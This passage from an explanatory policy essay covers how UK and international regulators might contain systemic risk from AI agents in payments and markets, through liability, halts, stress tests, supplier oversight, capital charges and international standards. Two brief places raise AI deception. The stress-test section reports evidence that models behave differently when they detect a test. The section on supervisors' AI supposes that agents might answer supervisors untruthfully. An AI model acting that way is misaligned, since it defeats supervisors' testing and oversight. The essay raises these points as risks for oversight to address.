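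The rules also have to cover every company that competes. Many of the companies that want to shop and pay on customers' behalf are technology companies, and TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, has asked for clarity about who is accountable when unregulated technology providers are involved. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) applies to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, and some of their agents could fall within financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

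Minimum rules can also protect large firms from competition by small ones. If compliance costs every firm £2 million a year, a bank that makes a billion payments pays 0.2p per payment, while a start-up that makes ten million pays 20p. Scaling the rules to a firm's size would help, but a small firm's agent can still be dangerous.

GFMA (2026), a trade body for large firms in wholesale markets, told the FSB that its practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. A detailed rule about today's agents may well be out of date in two years. But a firm that decides for itself which controls are proportionate can loosen them to match its least careful competitor.

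### When the loss is larger than the firm

Liability can't take from a firm more than the firm has. Suppose a payment company with £10 million of capital could save £1 million a year by giving its agent wide authority, with a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs others £500 million. The expected harm is £5 million a year. But the company can lose at most its £10 million, so its own expected loss is only £100,000:

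loss the firm counts = chance of failure × the smaller of the harm and its capital

The company therefore delegates, even under perfectly enforced strict liability. A company with less capital has even less reason to be careful, and a large group could put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with little capital. After its losses in 2012, Knight Capital needed $400 million from outside investors within days to survive.

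Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. The FCA already recommends that firms consider cyber insurance, according to Mondaq. An insurer that had to cover the full £500 million would charge at least £5 million a year, and the company would no longer gain by delegating. But insurers depend on losses happening at different times. If 200 insured firms run the same model and a fault hits them all on the same day, the claims come to £100 billion. Insurers would probably exclude such an event or cap what they pay, so the worst losses would still fall on whoever bears them without insurance.

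A permission limit restricts losses in advance. If the company's bank refuses to let the agent commit more than £8 million before a person renews its authority, the company can pay for whatever the agent sends to the wrong place. But the limit doesn't cover harm that spreads in other ways. An agent that sends no money can still flood a shared payment system with faulty instructions and stop everyone else's payments.

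## System-wide rules and coordination

A bank can limit its own agents, insure against their mistakes and keep clerks who could replace them, but it can't control other banks' agents and usually can't see how much authority they have. In the example of ten banks with shared losses, a bank that refused to delegate gave up 3 and spared the other nine a total of 18. All ten would do better if they refused together, but the law may stop them from making that agreement.

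### When competitors may agree to slow down

Suppose the ten banks promise each other that until 2029 no agent will approve a loan without a loan officer. The promise might prevent a disaster, but it would also look like a cartel to a competition authority, because rivals would have agreed not to offer customers a faster service. British and EU law forbid agreements between competitors that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

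Safety is a weak defence in US antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

In Britain such an agreement can still be lawful if it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to, and leaves real competition in place. The promise about loans would probably fail this test. Borrowers would lose their quick answers while much of the benefit went to depositors and taxpayers, and a ban on every automatic approval goes further than the danger requires.

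A narrower agreement has a better chance of being allowed. The banks might agree to hold for an hour any payment above £250,000 that an agent makes to a new recipient, so that a person can recall it. The customers who wait are the ones the delay protects from fraud, and the banks still compete on everything else. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. But the banks would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement met the conditions, and they could be fined up to 10% of their turnover if they were wrong.

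In July 2026 the Bank of England launched a forum where the most important firms exchange what they learn about the newest AI models, with the FCA and the Treasury present. Banks can share lessons about attacks and faults fairly safely, but not plans to raise agents' limits, because rivals who know each other's plans can coordinate without signing an agreement.

A regulator can instead decide how quickly all firms may give their agents more authority. It could let every bank's agents pay up to £10,000 without approval this year, and £25,000 next year if near-misses stay rare. British competition law exempts what firms do to comply with a legal requirement, so firms could all keep to this limit without breaching it. Such a rule helps North and South if they are in the prisoner's dilemma but harms them if delegation would have benefited both, so the regulator has to judge which situation they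 are in.

Legal 500 reports that the FCA is not asking for new powers over AI for now and wants to make full use of its existing ones.

### What the Financial Policy Committee concluded

On 19 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions in payments and markets "continued to appear limited" (*Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026). It said that safeguards had to keep pace as firms adopted more agents and gave them more authority. It also said that actions each firm intended could still produce "destabilising collective outcomes", including through agents at different firms reacting to each other.

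The last judgement supports the claim that sensible choices can add up to a fragile system, but the Committee called this a possibility and did not estimate how likely it is.

The Committee was most urgent about customers' agents, where it wanted answers "rapidly" on who is accountable and who pays. On the system as a whole, it said only that the adequacy of safeguards would need to be assessed as agents became faster and more autonomous. If the Committee makes a formal recommendation to the PRA and the FCA, they must follow it or explain why they won't. It has made none about AI agents, and the two that its record lists as still open concern pensions and mortgages.

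From 18 March 2027, firms will have to report more about the suppliers they depend on. These reports should show which banks share a model supplier, but they won't necessarily show how much money the banks' AI agents are allowed to move.

### A trading halt at 5%

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, including the simulations in Project Logos, and didn't propose a rule. A kill switch could cut off particular agents, such as all those that run on a faulty model, whereas a circuit breaker stops everyone.

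In the market from the earlier example, £1 billion of sales lowers prices by 1%, and each 1% fall makes agents sell another £0.8 billion, so a 2% shock grows to 10%. The effect of a halt can be shown by adding a rule that stops all trading for 15 minutes once prices are down 5%.

The agents' third round of selling pushes the fall in prices past 5%. If each round lasts a second, this happens three seconds after the bad news, before anyone has finished reading it. The 15-minute halt gives people time to read it before trading resumes.

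By that point the agents have sold £3 billion. A 5% fall leads them to sell £4 billion in total, so another £1 billion of orders is waiting when trading resumes. If nothing has changed by then, those orders set off the rest of the cascade and prices still end up 10% down. But if people use the 15 minutes to find buyers for £1 billion of shares, the cascade stops and prices stay 5% down. The halt therefore helps only if people use it to do something useful, such as checking whether the bad news is true.

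Agents can also anticipate the halt. Suppose an agent must raise cash today by selling shares that have fallen from £100 to £96. If it waits, it can sell at £98 if the market recovers or, with no halt rule, at £95 if the market keeps falling. Waiting risks £1 to gain £2, so the agent sells immediately only if it puts the chance of a further fall above two thirds.

With the halt rule, the agent can't sell after a further fall until trading resumes, when it may get only £90. Waiting then risks losing £6 to gain £2, so the agent sells immediately if the chance of a further fall is more than one in four.

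These early sales can cause the halt. In this market, an initial fall of 0.8% would normally grow to 4% and stop there. If agents that fear a halt then sell another £1 billion, the fall reaches 5% and trading stops.

China had a similar rule for four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early on the first day and within half an hour of opening on the fourth, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Many economists blamed the falls on investors rushing to sell before the next halt, though Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

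Most of those sellers were people, who hesitate for different lengths of time. Agents built on one model might all work out the same threshold and sell in the same second. An exchange could keep the trigger secret, but cautious agents might then start selling at 2%.

A kill switch avoids some of this, because agents can't easily predict when officials will use it. But officials would first have to know which agents run on which model. Using the switch would also stop agents that were buying, and could leave others halfway through a transaction. If a fund's agent had bought £100 million of shares and was about to take out protection against a fall, the fund would be left with the whole risk.

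The strongest objection to halts is that many bonds and loans are traded in private deals between two firms. Halts work well on an exchange, where one operator sees the price and can stop everyone from trading. The economist Tobias Adrian (2026) warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that AI may bring the speed of exchanges to private markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective.

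Payments have the same weakness, because a halt can't recall an instant payment that has already been sent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, where nothing can intercept an irreversible action, no circuit breaker changes the eventual chance of a catastrophe.

### Stress tests with the agents in them

An ordinary stress test measures how each firm would cope with a given shock, and it can miss the effects firms have on each other. Suppose ten funds each plan to sell £0.5 billion of shares in a crisis. A fund that tests its plan alone expects its own sale to lower prices by 0.5%, but prices fall 5% if all ten sell.

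In a Bank of England exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 firms described what they would do in a market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect, and the firms then answered again. Breeden said that AI makes such exercises more important. She also mentioned a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulated copy on which a central bank could test scenarios.

Agents should be easier to test this way than people. The exercise with 50 firms took well over a year. Supervisors could run copies of 50 firms' agents through a thousand simulated crises in a night and see which crises made them all sell.

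The work is at an early stage. The Committee's November record describes changes to the Bank's tests to cover "frontier AI-enabled threats", which sounds more like cyberattacks than trading agents.

The main difficulty is that an agent may behave differently in a crisis than it did in the test. A supplier could replace the model a week later. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life. If an agent can tell that a crisis is simulated, even many successful tests show little about how it would act in a real one. Adrian has a similar worry about lending, where AI systems will face their real test when many borrowers stop paying. Supervisors could reduce the problem by repeating the test whenever the model changes and sending agents simulated prices through their usual channels.

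### Suppliers that regulators can inspect

Britain has gone furthest with its rules on critical third parties. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the regulators' advice. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then jointly oversee the services that the financial system depends on. The first four designations, which took effect on 13 July 2026, cover the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Oracle's British company.

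On 17 November the Treasury designated five more critical third parties: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). This second group extends beyond cloud computing to investment technology and payments, as The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* points out. The EU had already designated 19 providers under its own law, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

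The Treasury Committee had asked for AI and cloud companies. The nine include cloud companies, but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The regime also has narrow aims. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and designation isn't the same as authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The Treasury can designate any number of suppliers but expects the number to stay small. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), published in July, stressed that financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. It is still undecided who should pay for the oversight, and Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) gives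 19 January 2027 as the deadline for views.

Resilience mostly means that a service keeps running and recovers quickly. Recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed why this matters. Other financial institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to manage investments, and an outage would leave them unable to see their risks. The regime is meant for that kind of failure. But Aladdin could also keep running and give every user the same wrong estimate of risk. They may then all sell the same bonds, and a supplier could pass every resilience test while this happened. The Financial Policy Committee has conceded that the regime would "only partially address" some risks from the most advanced AI.

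Regulators could extend their oversight of suppliers to how well a model works, and Reed and colleagues argue that they will have to. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it. The bank doesn't know those weaknesses, so rules that put all the responsibility on the bank rely on knowledge it doesn't have. Microsoft, itself a supplier, helped pay for this research, which makes the conclusion that suppliers should be regulated a little more convincing.

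The drawback of inspecting models is that the regulator may seem to vouch for them. Banks might then choose the same approved models and become more alike.

### Variety by rule or by price

Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on a single foundation model. A regulator could do this with a cap, for instance by forbidding any one model to run more than half of all trading agents. The proposal is still academic, and nobody has worked out who would have to stop using a popular model once it reached the cap.

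It might also achieve very little. In the earlier example, moving half the firms from model A to the slightly worse model B cut the market's typical error from £10 to £7.25, but only because the two models' errors were unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the market's error falls only to £9.17, and at 0.9 only to £9.99. Since the best models tend to make the same mistakes, a rule that only counts how many firms use each brand of model could force half the market onto a worse one for almost no benefit. Requiring funds to use different thresholds for selling may add variety with less loss of accuracy.

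A charge for using a common model would leave the choice of model to the firm. Regulators already make some banks hold more capital because their failure would hurt others, and in Britain this buffer is between 1% and 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets had to hold another 0.5%, or £500 million, because its agents use the same model as everyone else's. If capital costs the bank 5 percentage points more than borrowing, the requirement would cost it £25 million a year. The bank would keep the common model only if that model were worth at least £25 million a year more than the next best one.

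A liquidity charge would suit fast bank runs better. Banks must hold cash and easily sold assets against the deposits they could lose in a bad month. In the 40-minute run, agents controlled £3 billion of a bank's £10 billion in deposits. The bank would hold £300 million against those deposits if regulators assumed that 10% could be withdrawn, and £1.5 billion if they assumed 50%. With the extra £1.2 billion, it could pay out £3.2 billion instead of £2 billion and would survive the hour. If those assets earn 1 percentage point less than loans, holding the extra amount costs £12 million a year, which gives the bank a reason to consider whether allowing customers' agents is worth the cost.

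Neither charge is close to becoming a rule. The Committee's November record is about lowering capital requirements, for reasons unrelated to agents. Together, its changes cut the main requirement for major UK banks by about half a percentage point. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, will consult in December on revising its 2008 principles for managing liquidity, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). The consultation would be a natural place to ask how fast deposits move when agents control them, but the announcement doesn't mention agents.

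Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no real equivalent of bank capital for the risks agents create. Capital can cover the loss on a bad loan, but it can't restart a payment system or recover money that has reached a fraudster. A capital charge also requires a measure of how similar two firms' agents are, and nobody has a good one. The charge applies only to institutions subject to capital rules, so the riskiest agents might move to hedge funds.

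### Supervisors' AI connected to firms' AI

Danielsson thinks most authorities are preparing for the wrong problem. He doubts that penalties and damage to reputation can control decisions that banks have handed to AI, since an algorithm doesn't mind losing its bonus. (Its owners still do, which is why liability can work.) His proposals give the authorities AI of their own:

- Supervisors' AI would connect directly to firms' AI and ask it how it would respond to events or to new rules.
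- Authorities in several countries would train a shared model through federated learning, in which each trains on its own data and passes on only the resulting numbers.
- Central banks would set up facilities that lend automatically, perhaps at the moment when private AI is deciding whether to run.
- Supervisors would record which AI each part of a bank uses, how the supplier trained it and where the bank bought it.

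The direct connection could reveal a run before it starts. Suppose a supervisor asks 50 firms' agents how much they would withdraw from a bank after a bad rumour, and each answers £100 million. No single answer is alarming, but together they come to £5 billion, and the bank has only £2 billion in cash.

But a firm's agent might not answer truthfully, or might answer truthfully and then act differently later that day. Asking about a bank could also start a rumour about it, unless the supervisor asked about many banks every day.

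Automatic lending carries a larger danger, because banks that know money will arrive within seconds of a shock have less reason to hold cash, and their agents may learn exactly what triggers the loans. For this reason, central banks usually leave some doubt about whether they will help. An automatic facility works only if they remove that doubt, though they could limit the harm by lending only against assets that a bank has pledged in advance.

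Danielsson is also too confident about federated learning. He says there is practically no way to trace the shared numbers back to individual data, but researchers have reconstructed training data from such numbers in some experiments. And if every supervisor used the same model, they would all miss the same things.

These proposals come from one economist, Danielsson, and his co-authors. Authorities still use AI mostly for research and paperwork, and Danielsson suspects that most would struggle to build systems as good as those of the firms they supervise. His simplest proposal, a record of who uses which AI systems, requires no AI, and most of the other proposals here depend on it.

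### What holds a common floor in place

A country that adopts any of these rules alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Bank regulators addressed a similar problem in 1988, when the Basel Committee's members agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets.

The Basel Committee can't force anyone to follow its standard. The standard became an effective minimum because members wrote it into their own laws and because breaking away had consequences. The United States and Britain had first reached a deal with each other in 1987. The two countries hosted the largest financial centres, so banks from elsewhere had good reason to worry about losing access to them. The standard also produced a single number that supervisors and investors could compare across banks.

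A threat of this kind could also discourage lenient rules on AI agents. The small financial centre in the earlier example gained £20 million a year from lenient rules. If access to its neighbours' markets is worth £60 million a year, the centre can expect to lose money from leniency once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that they will shut its firms out.

The Basel capital minimum has also weakened, mostly without anyone repealing it. From 2004 the standard let large banks use their own models to judge the risk of their assets. A £100 loan with full weight needs £8 of capital. If the bank's model halves the weight, the loan needs only £4, and the bank still reports a capital ratio of 8%. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its total weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard weights. Across a portfolio of such loans,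 the bank would therefore need at least £5.80 of capital for each £100.

Countries then delayed putting the 2017 agreement into law. In January 2025 the PRA moved its start date to 2027 because it wanted to see what the United States would do, and the EU postponed part of its own rules for much the same reason. These delays are clearer evidence that governments watch each other than anything officials have said about AI agents. Reviews by other members embarrass a country but don't force it to comply. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded EU capital rules "materially non-compliant", and some of the exceptions it had criticised were still in place a decade later.

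Self-interest gives countries some reason to keep to international minimum standards. The Financial Policy Committee argued in November that Britain, as a global financial centre, needs other countries to have strong rules because their crises hurt it too. If Britain set its own rules far below the international standard, it would find it harder to ask others to meet that standard.

AI agents have no equivalent of the 8% capital requirement for banks. A rule that people must oversee high-risk actions can mean almost anything, much as a bank's own risk weights could. One possible measure is the most money an agent can commit before a person can stop it, which was £9 million in the example of the manufacturer's treasury agent. Supervisors in different countries could check this figure, though banks would soon argue about what counts as one agent.

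The Financial Stability Board can collect information, recommend practices and review how its members apply them, but it can't fine a bank, write a law or close a country's market to foreign firms. AI is among its priorities for 2027, and it will publish its programme early that year. Its most useful contribution might be a shared definition of an agent's authority, which national regulators could write into binding rules.

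International testing of AI models may be easier to agree on than limits for agents, since one test result is useful everywhere. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called for more cooperation on testing models before and after release, especially with China. Bloomberg responded to its designation by asking for a coherent global approach. A supplier that sells the same service in many countries has a reason to want one set of rules, and could be a useful ally.

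### What each proposal can reach

The proposals act on different parts of the problem. The table treats each as if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Incentive to race | Correlated decisions | Speed of events | Ability to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limit on agents' authority | Reduces it among the firms covered | Little effect | Slows the largest actions | Keeps people in practice at approving them |
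| Trading halt or kill switch | No effect | May increase them near the trigger | Buys minutes | Gives time to cancel orders |
| Stress tests with agents | No effect | Reveal them | Show how fast a crisis would move | Can test whether firms cope without agents |
| Oversight of critical third parties | No effect | Little effect beyond shared outages | Little effect | Speeds recovery after an outage |
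| Rules for variety among models | No effect | Reduce them if the models really differ | Little effect | Give firms a second supplier |
| Capital or liquidity charges | Reduce it by making delegation dearer | Reduce them if the charge tracks shared models | Liquidity buys time in a run | Little effect |
| Supervisors' AI linked to firms' | May add to it | Reveals them | Helps authorities respond in time | Little effect |
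| International floor | Reduces it between governments | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |

Only common limits, charges and an international minimum standard change what a firm or country gains by being first to give AI agents more authority. Work on critical suppliers and simulations is further along, but it doesn't change that gain. A common limit is the easiest of the three measures to start with, because a regulator can set one without measuring how similar two models are or waiting for other countries. It could first apply to large, irreversible payments to new recipients, since an hour's delay would be a minor inconvenience for customers, who may lose the full payment if there is a mistake.
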